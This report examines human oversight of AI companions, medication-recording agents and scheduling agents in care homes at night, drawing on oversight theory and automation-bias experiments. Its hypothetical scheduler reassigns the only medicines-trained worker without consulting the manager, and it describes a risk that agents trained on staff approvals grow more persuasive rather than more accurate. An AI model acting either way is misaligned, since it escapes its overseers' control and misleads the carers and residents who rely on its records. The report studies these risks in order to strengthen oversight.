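# Human oversight of AI agents in elder care when no staff are present

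## AI systems that act while residents are alone

Older people who need daily help increasingly live with software that talks to them, records their care, or works out which worker comes to them next. Staff cannot be everywhere at night, so a frail person may spend hours with no worker in the room while the software keeps running. Human oversight means that people check such a system, correct it, and stop it when necessary. This is harder when the nearest worker is two floors down or a phone call away than when a nurse is beside the bed.

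### Who is nearby

Care home residents may need help at any hour. Staff are always in the building, but the night shift is small and moves from room to room, so most residents are alone for most of the night. A 2024 US federal rule would have set minimum staffing for nursing homes, but Congress delayed it in 2025 and the Trump administration then eliminated it, according to the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic minority staff in *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026).

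Assisted living residents have their own room or flat and get help with meals, washing and medicines. The National Center for Health Statistics reports in *Long-Term Care Providers and Services Users in the United States* that the US had about 31,415 assisted living and similar communities in 2025, with about a million residents. Of these communities, 62% had 25 residents or fewer. More than half of residents lived in a community with its own dementia unit, and a person with dementia may be unable to notice when an AI system makes a mistake.

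In a private home, a worker comes for a scheduled visit and then leaves. Nobody from the care provider (the organisation that runs the service) is there until the next visit.

A care worker may be in the room, elsewhere on site, or reachable only from a distance. How close the worker is limits what she can still put right. A worker in the room can take back the wrong tablet. One elsewhere on site can arrive within minutes, unless another resident needs her more. A manager on the phone can change a rota or ring an ambulance, but cannot help someone up from the floor.

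### What the systems do

An AI companion is a conversational program or robot meant to keep an older person company, remind them of things and encourage them. Khalil, Ahmad and Ali (2025), in *Redefining Elderly Care with Agentic AI*, describe language models that draw on earlier conversations, adjust their tone to the user, and bring up music, photos or stories from the person's past. Some companions have bodies. Melbourne aged care homes took in a robot called Abi during the COVID-19 pandemic to counter isolation, as Barratt (2025) reports in *What kind of intelligence belongs in aged care?*

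The medication administration record, or MAR, is the log of which medicine each resident was due, given, refused or missed. The next carer works from it, so a false entry can lead to a missed or double dose. A medication-recording agent writes or completes MAR entries from speech, sensors or dispenser data. The component technologies already exist as separate products. *A New Era of Care* (National Council on Aging, 2026) describes a pill dispenser that releases doses at set times and tracks what it has released. It also describes software that turns a conversation between clinician and patient into clinical notes, though its makers designed it for doctors and nurses in clinics rather than for home care.

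A scheduling system assigns staff to shifts, residents or home visits, and may change the assignments by itself. The versions the Council describes mostly just forecast how many staff an employer will need and propose a schedule to the manager.

Whether software proposes actions or carries them out matters more for oversight than whether it deals with medication or rotas. Fixed automation follows a rule that somebody wrote in advance, such as opening a dispenser at eight or turning on a lamp when a resident gets out of bed. Decision support produces a suggestion, such as a draft rota, which has no effect until a person acts on it. An AI agent is software that is given a goal and then chooses and carries out several actions without a person approving each one.

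Product labels are a poor guide to which of these a care provider has bought. Toersen (2026), in *AI Agents in Care Homes*, written for the software company The Access Group, separates tools from agents by whether a worker has to prompt them. A tool turns speech into a care note on request, while an agent detects that a care-plan review is overdue, drafts a summary from recent notes and alerts the senior carer without being asked. A person still sees everything that agent produces, and Toersen lists even rostering suggestions as emerging rather than available now. The UK Department of Health and Social Care, in *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), says AI-backed sensors have "the capability to think independently", but it describes software that predicts problems and sends alerts.

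### Three tests of agentic behaviour

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, set the labels aside and looked at behaviour. Theirs is a scoping review, which maps the research that exists without pooling its results. They put three tests to each published report:

1. Does the system carry out a sequence of more than one action towards a goal?
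2. Does information that arises while it runs change what it does next, beyond the wording of a reply?
3. Depending on that information, does it use an outside tool or source, change something in its surroundings, or hand the case over to someone?

Simple if-then branching can pass the second test, so passing it does not show that a system is sophisticated. A system can also pass all three tests while a nurse signs off on everything it produces, because the tests do not cover human approval. Such a system would not be an agent under the definition given above.

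An AI companion passes the third test only if it routes the case to somebody. Talking with the resident is not enough, even if the companion advises her to seek professional help. For example, telling a distressed resident to press her call bell still counts as talking, while a companion that raises the alarm itself has started to act.

El Arab and colleagues screened 640 records and kept 28 reports, 23 of them published in 2026. Thirteen met all three tests, four gave too little information to tell, and eleven failed at least one. The thirteen include four robotics reports that involved no nurses or patients, and systems that researchers tried only on stored records, written cases or sample questions. Only two evaluated live work shared between nurses and AI, one in hospital outpatient reception and the other in phone calls to patients before a procedure. Neither took place in elder care.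 None of the 28 evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error, including who has to explain it, who investigates, who tells the family and who puts it right.

The counts deserve some caution because several of the reports counted share authors or platforms, and the reviewers did not calculate how often they agreed before discussing their codes. A missing evaluation also doesn't prove that a hospital had no arrangements of its own. Still, in both live studies a nurse was responsible for checking the system, and a care home may have nobody free to do that at night.

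### Three modes of oversight

A person can check an AI system at three different moments.

Under approval before action, the system proposes an action and nothing happens until a person agrees. A manager who receives a draft schedule oversees the system this way. This is the strictest and slowest mode of oversight, and at night it requires someone to be awake.

Under monitoring with power to intervene, a person watches the system act, or receives alerts, and can stop or correct it. One example is the outpatient reception trial in El Arab and colleagues' review. Patients talked mainly to an audio chatbot, and when the software detected uncertainty in an answer, a nurse reviewed or changed it at once. Across 2,164 patients, satisfaction was higher than with nurses alone (3.91 against 3.39), and safety ratings did not differ significantly. But the detector missed six of the 40 answers that were,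 in retrospect, uncertain or potentially harmful, so the nurse received no alert for those six.

In review afterwards, a person checks logs or samples of actions already taken. The phone system comes close to this. It made 1,606 calls, in which it gave approved instructions, collected answers and passed on concerns that met set criteria. A registered nurse then had to review and sign off every call. The nurse could ring a patient back, but only after the patient had heard what the system said. Its operators had also barred the system from giving medication advice, which ruled out one dangerous kind of mistake before any call began.

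The oversight modes define when a person checks the system. The check is useful only if that person understands what the system is doing, has time to judge it and can change the outcome.

### How much elder care uses AI

Many care providers in England already use digital systems that an AI agent could connect to. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) covers 1,085 care providers who chose to answer in February and March 2025. Of these, 53% used electronic medication administration records and 63% used digital rostering. In addition, 43% had monitoring sensors, a category that includes acoustic sensors that can alert night staff to sounds, and 14% used audio assistants such as smart speakers in care. The survey had no category for AI, so these figures do not measure how many providers use AI agents.

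Estimates of AI use itself are far apart:

| Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US nursing facilities | 2025 | 4.5% used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 3.1% in 2023 |
| 465 US home-care agencies | 2026 | 57.1% using, testing or evaluating AI |
| 122 UK homecare agencies | spring 2026 | 70% using or piloting AI |

The nursing-facility figure is probably out of date. It comes from US Census Bureau data in a journal study that Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Lag Other Health Care Settings in AI Adoption* (2025) summarises. AI use across all US health care and social assistance businesses had reached 27.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. However, that sector covers far more than elder care, and the survey question was reworded, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

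The two high figures come from companies that sell software to such agencies. *HHAeXchange Releases 2026 Homecare Insights Survey Showing Increased AI Adoption in HCBS* (Pennic, 2026) reports the American figure, which counts agencies that are only evaluating AI along with those that use it. Scheduling and shift filling ranked highest in that survey, at 37.8%. Birdie's *Home care technology in 2026* (2026) reports the British figure. Among the agencies using or piloting AI, 31% applied it to care notes and 23% to managing medicines. However, ChatGPT was the most common tool, at 63%, and only 29% used AI built into their care management software. These results suggest office staff typing questions into a chatbot more than AI agents working in care records.

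The Department of Health and Social Care said in its September 2026 guidance for providers that many of them had not yet introduced any AI. LeadingAge's *AI Literacy Is Rising Across Aging Services* (2026) found that 55% of respondents at American non-profit senior living and care organisations reported people or teams with meaningful AI skills, up from 13% a year before. Respondents ranked resident-facing uses below operational efficiency when asked where AI could do the most.

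Evaluation of these systems has lagged behind their use. Housing LIN's *AI State of the Nation Report* (2026) found that in UK supported and specialist housing, a related sector, eight of 33 respondents had evaluated their use of AI and five of 40 had involved residents in decisions about it. The National Council on Aging found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of the home-care products it looked at.

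None of these figures separates software that drafts text from software that takes actions, or counts the systems that run while no worker is in the room, so they cannot show how many residents already spend the night with an AI agent operating around them.

### A care home at 2 a.m.

A hypothetical care home has 60 residents and two care workers on duty at 2 a.m. If each worker is with one resident, the other 58 have staff on site but nobody in the room with them. Only one worker is trained to give medicines. The manager is asleep at home and can be reached only by phone.

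Some bedrooms have an AI companion. A recording agent picks up speech through the workers' handsets and writes to the medication administration record (MAR). A scheduler manages the rotas for this home and a second home across town owned by the same care provider. The three events below take place on different nights.

A resident tells her AI companion that she is leaving now to meet her husband, who is dead. She may be about to put on her coat and look for the front door, she may mean that she wants to die, or she may be half asleep and remembering. The companion has little besides her words to judge by, and both workers are at the far end of the building.

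A recording agent can log a dose that no one has given. For example, one worker in the corridor might mention to another that a resident is due a dose at two o'clock. The agent overhears this and logs the dose as given, although the tablet is still in the trolley. The false entry looks like any other in the medication administration record (MAR).

An AI scheduler is set to keep two workers on shift in each of two care homes. When a night worker at the second home calls in sick, the scheduler sends the medicines-trained worker from the first home across town, calls in a relief worker who lives near the first home to replace her, and updates both rotas. Each home has two people on shift again, but neither worker at the first home, which has 60 residents, can give medicines, and the day staff don't arrive until seven.

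## What makes oversight meaningful

On the night the AI scheduler sends the medicines-trained worker across town, the manager of the first home is still in charge. She is responsible for the rota and her phone is on, but nobody asks her about the swap, which she would have refused. Whether she is overseeing the scheduler that night depends on what oversight means, and people in adult social care have not settled that.

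*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) found wide support for keeping a "human in the loop" but no clear definition of what that means in practice. Contributors asked what meaningful review, challenge and accountability look like in a busy workplace. Lacey wrote the briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a British body that advises the care sector. It draws on four discussions with technology suppliers, two with sector partners, and one session on 5 August 2026, mainly about consent, with 54 participants from local authorities and a range of social care roles. Lacey states that the briefing is not formal research, and it does not report how many contributors held each view. It is reasonable evidence that people who buy and govern these tools lack a working definition of "human in the loop", but weak evidence about night staff in care homes.

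A rough test of meaningful oversight is whether the overseer has enough understanding, enough time and the power to change the outcome. Two academic accounts are more precise, and they give different answers when the overseer is off site.

### Conditions on the person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" as the same thing. An overseer can reliably prevent a harm only if she meets four conditions: causal power (some action would prevent the harm), epistemic access (she knows about the harm and the action), self-control (she can carry the action through) and fitting intentions (she wants to prevent the harm).

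An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or her workplace ignores her decisions by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive. A night worker who has to leave a resident half-washed to reach the front door has a real but unattractive option. Pressing "reject" on a medication entry is a pseudo-option if the next carer's screen still shows the dose as given.

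Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would lead to. This knowledge can have gaps as long as it is enough for the job. In elder care, much of it concerns the resident rather than the software. As Min and Min (2026) point out in *AI in Long-Term Care*, a fall alert makes sense only to someone who knows how the resident usually moves, which medicines have changed, and how well the resident thinks and remembers. An agency worker on her first night might understand the AI companion perfectly and still not know that a resident who says she is going to meet her husband is a widow.

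Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course open to her and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a task dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander, such as watching a dashboard at 3 a.m. Having fitting intentions means that she is trying to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due weight. A conflict of roles is more likely to undermine this than malice is. The paper's example is a personnel manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. A care worker who must check the record and also finish her round is in a similar position.

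On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A night worker who had no way of knowing about a false entry is therefore not morally responsible for missing it, whatever the rota says about her duties. Somebody else may be, such as the manager who designed the task. A care provider can use the list of four conditions to find what is missing on a particular night. But all four come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

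Many care workers' jobs give them too little power and knowledge for meaningful oversight. *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop* (Sucharitrak, 2026) reviews 65 sources on AI and nursing assistants, who do as much as 90% of the hands-on care in American nursing homes but have no authority over clinical decisions. Managers and vendors choose the tools the assistants use. In a Swedish survey the review cites, only 52.1% of assistant nurses had training in the care technology they were expected to use. The evidence is limited because few of the 65 sources looked at nursing assistants separately. Still, a provider should check what a nursing assistant is allowed to change before naming her as its overseer.

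### Conditions on the whole system

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which is mainly about weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) assess the people, software and procedures together, and set tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. An image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies shows how tracking can fail. It was reacting to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

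A recording agent that logs a dose after overhearing two workers in the corridor is tracking talk about medicines, when its entry should depend on whether the resident swallowed the tablet. On most days residents do take the tablets that workers mention, so the agent's accuracy could look good for months while the problem went unnoticed.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. A care home also fails the condition if the developers know that their software confuses "due" with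 "given" but the manager who answers for the records does not. The purpose of tracing is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is responsible afterwards.

This account allows a system to count as under meaningful human control even when it pursues bad goals. A scheduler that carries out an owner's wish to spend as little as possible on night staff could meet both conditions. The conditions protect residents only if the provider has decided that residents' safety is among the reasons the software must respond to.

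### The manager asleep at home

Neither paper discusses an on-call manager, but the two accounts lead to different verdicts on her.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control does not require closeness in space or time. Suppose the manager understands the scheduler, accepts responsibility for it, and has set it never to leave a home without a medicines-trained worker. Its decisions then reflect her reasons, and the arrangement can count as being under meaningful control even when nobody is awake to watch it. They would also expect her to have checked the scheduler in advance. Their example is a pilot, who should check before take-off whether the cockpit systems will let him do his duty, because in an emergency it is too late to find out.

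The conditions in Sterz and colleagues apply to a person facing a particular risk. They count adjusting a system's settings as oversight, so the manager counts as overseeing the risks her rule covers. Suppose the rule is in place, but the replacement worker is listed as medicines-trained although her certificate lapsed last week. The manager could fix this with one phone call, but she doesn't know about it. Without this epistemic access, she isn't an effective overseer of the swap until someone wakes her. Being reachable helps only if a person or a program notices a problem worth calling about.

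The stricter verdict seems right for anything the manager did not foresee, and the more generous one for what she foresaw. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a way to combine them in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that approving each action of an AI agent makes the agent pointless, while reviewing overall patterns often comes too late. Before the agent starts, a person should therefore specify its purpose, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't cover a situation, and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards, she should review what happened and revise these terms.

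Inspection matters because actions that look fine individually can form a bad pattern. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A scheduler has a proximal reason to fill tonight's empty shift and a distal reason to make sure a resident with dementia mostly sees faces she knows. It could make 30 swaps in a month, each defensible on its own, and still send her a stranger nearly every night.

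Their proposal is a philosophical argument that nobody has tried out in a care home. It covers a single person supervising agents, and they say it does not extend, without further work, to supervision by an institution, which includes care providers. The hand-over rules also work only if the software recognises the situation that should trigger them and someone answers in time. A manager on the phone may be soon enough for a problem with the rota, but if a resident is at the front door in her nightdress, somebody has to be in the building and free to go to her.

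### Signatures, liability, logs and presence

A signature is evidence that somebody agreed to an entry, but not that she could have known if it was false or done anything about it. Lacey's contributors insisted that employers have to build review, challenge and sign-off into the work and cannot assume that they happen. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. The result concerns how responsible people feel, not how many errors they catch, but it suggests that a mandatory signature meant to make staff feel in charge may make them feel less so.

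*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes controllers who remain legally liable for a system they can no longer steer. A care home manager may be in that position when an AI agent makes a false entry at night. Min and Min separate liability, which depends on the jurisdiction, from the duty to check an output, which the provider can assign before anything goes wrong. They want a named role, the designated verifier, with the authority to override or escalate an output and enough time to review it.

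Accountability can improve oversight or weaken it. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, as Sterz and colleagues note, but they may also stop overriding the system if every override means writing a report. If approving an entry takes one tap and rejecting it means filling in an incident form, a tired worker has a reason to approve. Baum and colleagues would first ask the person in charge for an explanation, even when she did nothing wrong, and blame her only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. That might make staff more willing to report mistakes.

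Vendors often offer transparency through logs, confidence scores and explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps to show that this covers only a small part of what oversight requires. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. A log only makes information available. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that explanations may be wrong and may anchor reviewers' judgment before they have formed their own view.

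Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate and train people. They warn that without these arrangements, the presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. Some rescues require staff in the building, but their presence alone isn't oversight of the software. A worker who is washing a resident in one room is not overseeing the AI companion in another. She may not know that it has raised an alarm, or that anyone expects her to respond.

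### Approving 180 entries at night

The figures in this example are illustrative. The recording agent in the 60-resident home has drafted three entries for each resident since the evening medicines round, and holds all 180 until somebody approves them. At 2 a.m. the medicines-trained worker starts going through them, which takes an hour at 20 seconds an entry. Her colleague is on a break, so no one is on the floor to answer call bells during that hour. Until she finishes, anyone who gives a dose is working from a record that is hours out of date.

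Formally, this is approval before action, but the reviewer has no epistemic access. The evening staff who gave the medicines have gone home. In 20 seconds she can read the resident's name, the medicine, the time and the word "given", but she can't tell whether the resident swallowed the tablet or somebody only mentioned it in a corridor. She would have to count what is left in the trolley to find out. If that takes two minutes an entry, she will need six hours to clear the queue, and the day staff arrive in five hours.

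The overseer has only partial causal power. She can reject an entry, but with nobody to ask, she may only be replacing a doubtful record with a blank one. While she is at the screen, she also has less power over everything else in the building. Her self-control is strained by what Mitchell and colleagues describe as approval fatigue, in which people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to them. An agent that is usually right makes this worse by encouraging automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Her good intentions also pull her away from the task, because the more she worries about the residents on the corridor, the faster she will clear the queue.

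Sampling would make the work manageable. Suppose she picks 18 of the 180 entries at random, spends two minutes on each, and recognises every false entry she looks at. That takes 36 minutes. Her chance of finding at least one false entry depends on how many there are:

| False entries among the 180 | Chance that a sample of 18 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | about 41% |
| 36 | about 99% |

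Checking a sample of the agent's medication entries is a good way to detect a correlated failure, meaning one fault that affects many residents at once, such as a software update that makes the agent read "due" as "given" throughout. Because most entries go unchecked, sampling will probably miss a single tablet that was recorded as given but is still in the trolley. It therefore restores meaningful oversight of the decision to keep the agent running, but not of each entry. That decision can usually wait a few hours, so a rested manager could do the sampling by day, and the night worker could stay on the floor.

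Approving only the risky entries comes closer to protecting individuals. Suppose a filter picks out 12, perhaps for insulin, blood thinners and doses where the record doesn't match the tablet count. At two minutes each, she can review them in 24 minutes and check them against something other than the agent's own account. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the ways to improve epistemic access. It probably does so for those 12 entries, if her colleague is back from break to cover the floor.

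The other 168 entries go into the record without approval, so oversight depends on the filter picking out the ones that need review. A filter that relies on the agent's own uncertainty would miss the corridor entry if the agent had transcribed the conversation clearly but misunderstood it, much as the detector in the outpatient reception trial let some problem answers through. Comparing entries with an independent source, such as a dispenser's count, is safer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and a provider could test its filter the same way. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use for other purposes.

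A third option is for the carer who gives each tablet to confirm the entry at the bedside. The 180 confirmations still take an hour in total, but she has just seen the resident swallow or refuse the tablet, and she stays near the residents while she confirms. This does not work in a private home where a dispenser releases the tablet after the carer has left, because no member of staff sees whether the resident takes it.

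## How well people catch AI errors

The sampling example assumed that the night worker recognises every false entry she looks at. Real reviewers miss some, and how well any rule that relies on human supervision of an AI system works depends on how many they miss. No one seems to have measured this in a care home at night. In simulations elsewhere in health care, clinicians overcame the AI's mistakes between 20% and 80% of the time.

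*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts that researchers studied over-reliance on automated advice long before AI agents existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together work on aviation, medicine and the military, and explained it by how people divide their attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians, and showed that relying too heavily on the software can lead clinicians to adopt wrong judgments.

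In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 government policies of this kind. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to justify using faulty software. He wanted public agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. A care provider could reasonably hold itself to the same standard.

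### Why people miss errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Deciding with the machine* illustrates from hospital nursing. An error of commission is following wrong advice. An error of omission is failing to act because the system hasn't raised an alert, as when a novice nurse puts off reporting that a patient is getting slightly worse. A worker who approves the false corridor entry makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she walks past a resident's door because the AI companion hasn't raised an alarm, and an approval queue can't prevent this because it contains nothing for her to approve.

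The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work and when they thought well of AI. The same worker may therefore catch more errors on a screen that makes corrections easy.

Reviewers become less vigilant over a shift. This can happen faster when the agent is accurate, because a reviewer may read hundreds of correct entries before reaching a false one.

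People lose skills over months or years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, but still have to take over when something unusual happens. A carer who has only ever approved an agent's medication entries may never learn to look for tablets hidden in residents' cheeks, whereas a carer who has always written her own entries knows which residents do this.

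### Experiments with clinicians

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) covers the task closest to a medicines check. Thirty American pharmacists compared a photo of a filled pill bottle with a reference photo, 100 times alone and 100 times with AI advice. Working alone, they rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, they rejected it 76.7% of the time, or 83.3% if the screen also showed how uncertain the AI was.

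On those figures, bad advice did little harm. However, each pharmacist saw only two bottles that the AI had wrongly approved, so the two displays differed by only two catches (25 of 30 against 23 of 30). The researchers had also lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors, and seeing errors so often probably kept them alert.

Doctors checking written drafts did much worse. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians rated the drafts trustworthy.

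One likely reason for the gap is that the pharmacists could see the pills and the reference image side by side, while a doctor reading a smooth paragraph has to remember or look up the fact that makes it wrong. The night worker with 180 drafted entries has the same problem as the doctor, unless she goes to the trolley and counts.

Attaching evidence to each entry can make errors harder to catch when the AI chooses the evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases,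 while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

Those are small numbers, and the physicians didn't defer blindly, since they resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time overall. But a recording agent could easily mislead people in the same way. It might attach an accurate transcript in which a worker mentions the two o'clock tablet, but which doesn't show that anyone gave the dose.

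Experience helps people catch AI errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a working product should produce, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad suggestions rather than how often they would encounter them.

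*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored simulated patients remotely and rated how worried they were about each. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means that they worried more about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Notes on the patient's data sometimes contradicted the prediction, but they had very little influence compared with the solid red bar that displayed the prediction.

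Time pressure may make mistakes from following wrong AI advice worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was similar with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger under pressure. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so 7% understates how often pathologists gave up a correct judgment when the AI was wrong.

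Some evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But clinicians in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Omissions, such as a medication refusal missing from the record, are also harder to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

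### Does supervising agents wear people down?

All these experiments were short. Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over months, supervising AI agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them.

One argument is that an agent takes more steps than its supervisor can follow, so she begins to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a clear plan is a sound one. Because the agent usually copes, she intervenes less and loses track of what is going on. She also does less of the underlying work and gets worse at it. When a rare failure comes, she is poorly prepared to notice it or take over.

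Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired people approve any answer that is short and sounds confident, later versions will tend to give more answers like that. For example, an agent that keeps care records and is trained on how often night staff accept its entries could get better at persuading tired staff without becoming more accurate.

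This is a position paper, and its claims are not equally well supported. Decades of research document over-reliance, but the evidence that agents in particular wear down their supervisors comes largely from programmers' accounts of their own work and early studies of other AI tools, including one of brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and gives no measured case.

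Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and the organisations that use agents. Developers could require reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's, group related actions so reviewers can judge them together, and use software for checks that need no judgment. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate the task, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and drop targets that reward fast approval. They could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

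Some of these measures would be hard to arrange in a home with two night workers. There may be nobody free to take over reviewing in a rotation, and it is difficult to ensure that reviewers don't benefit from a quick approval when approving lets them return to the residents. Regular practice without the agent is more realistic. The home could do one medicines round a week by hand, ideally in the daytime.

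Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's advice is not a dependable safeguard. The physicians in the dermatology experiment did this, and many still gave up correct answers. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own judgment, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when it came before. In the paper's own experiment with 50 pharmacists, the AI in one condition gave advice only when it disagreed with a pharmacist's decision. Trust dropped sharply when the AI disagreed with a correct decision. A care worker who has had several such mistaken challenges in a night may well ignore the next one, even if it is correct.

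One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a fair reply about the workload, but it doesn't show that the decline would last. Only a study that follows the same reviewers for a long time could test that.

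People who doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem accept that better tools are necessary. But they point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention that the reviewer is running out of, and that no screen design can fix a session that has gone on too long. The Ohio State result, where a red bar outweighed the supporting notes, supports this view.

One argument for keeping close oversight is that nobody has demonstrated that well-aligned AI would make it unnecessary, and existing rules require it now. AI trained on human preferences also inherits the weaknesses of the people who give the ratings. A simpler reason in a care home is that even a fully aligned recording agent can mishear a conversation in the corridor.

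### The worker who does the checking

The experiments mostly tested doctors, pharmacists and nursing students, but in a care home the person who corrects the AI is often a nursing assistant. Sucharitrak, who is a nursing assistant, calls this worker the "invisible human-in-the-loop". The assistant starts the recording, supplies the information and fixes mistakes, but has no authority to overrule the system's clinical conclusions.

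The assistant who helped a resident to bed may be the only person who knows that he spat out his tablet. If the software doesn't let her correct an entry saying he took it, the error stays in the record and affects later decisions. Letting her correct it also has a drawback, since she has to check the agent's draft notes instead of writing her own. Yet Sucharitrak finds that evaluations of such tools usually measure the time saved but not whether the notes were accurate or whether the assistant could revise them.

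Research on AI in nursing has mostly left out nursing assistants. A 2025 systematic review that Sucharitrak cited included no studies with nursing assistants and none in a long-term care facility. Sucharitrak predicts that involving assistants in choosing AI tools would make AI-assisted records more accurate, but nobody has tested this.

After an accident, such a worker may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, even when she had little control over the system.

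Suppose a resident in the 60-bed home misses a heart tablet because the night worker approved a false entry. The log records her name and the time of approval, but not that somebody else decided to give her 180 entries to check. Investigators who start from the log will reach her first and may stop there. Disciplining her would not shorten the queue for whoever works the next night.

Elish drew her main cases from aviation and nuclear power, and there are no figures on how often care workers take the blame for an AI error. A provider can reduce that risk cheaply by letting staff mark an entry as "not checked". The next carer would then know which entries to doubt, and the log would show how much checking staff had been able to do.

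### How many errors get through

The number of errors left in the record depends on three quantities:

errors left = entries × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If the recording agent makes 180 entries a night and gets 1 in 200 wrong, it averages 0.9 errors a night, or 27 in a 30-night month. A reviewer who catches 70% of them misses about eight. The other rows of the table use rates from the experiments, but none of the participants were checking medication records in a care home.

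| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Errors left per month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | about 22 |
| 33% | Physicians editing drafted replies | 18 |
| 70% | Assumed | about 8 |
| 81% | Pharmacists comparing photos without AI | about 5 |
| 88% | Human checking of speech-recognition notes | about 3 |

Each increase of ten percentage points in the catch rate removes 2.7 errors a month. Most of the remaining errors would probably do no harm, but a missed dose of a blood thinner or a second dose of insulin could.

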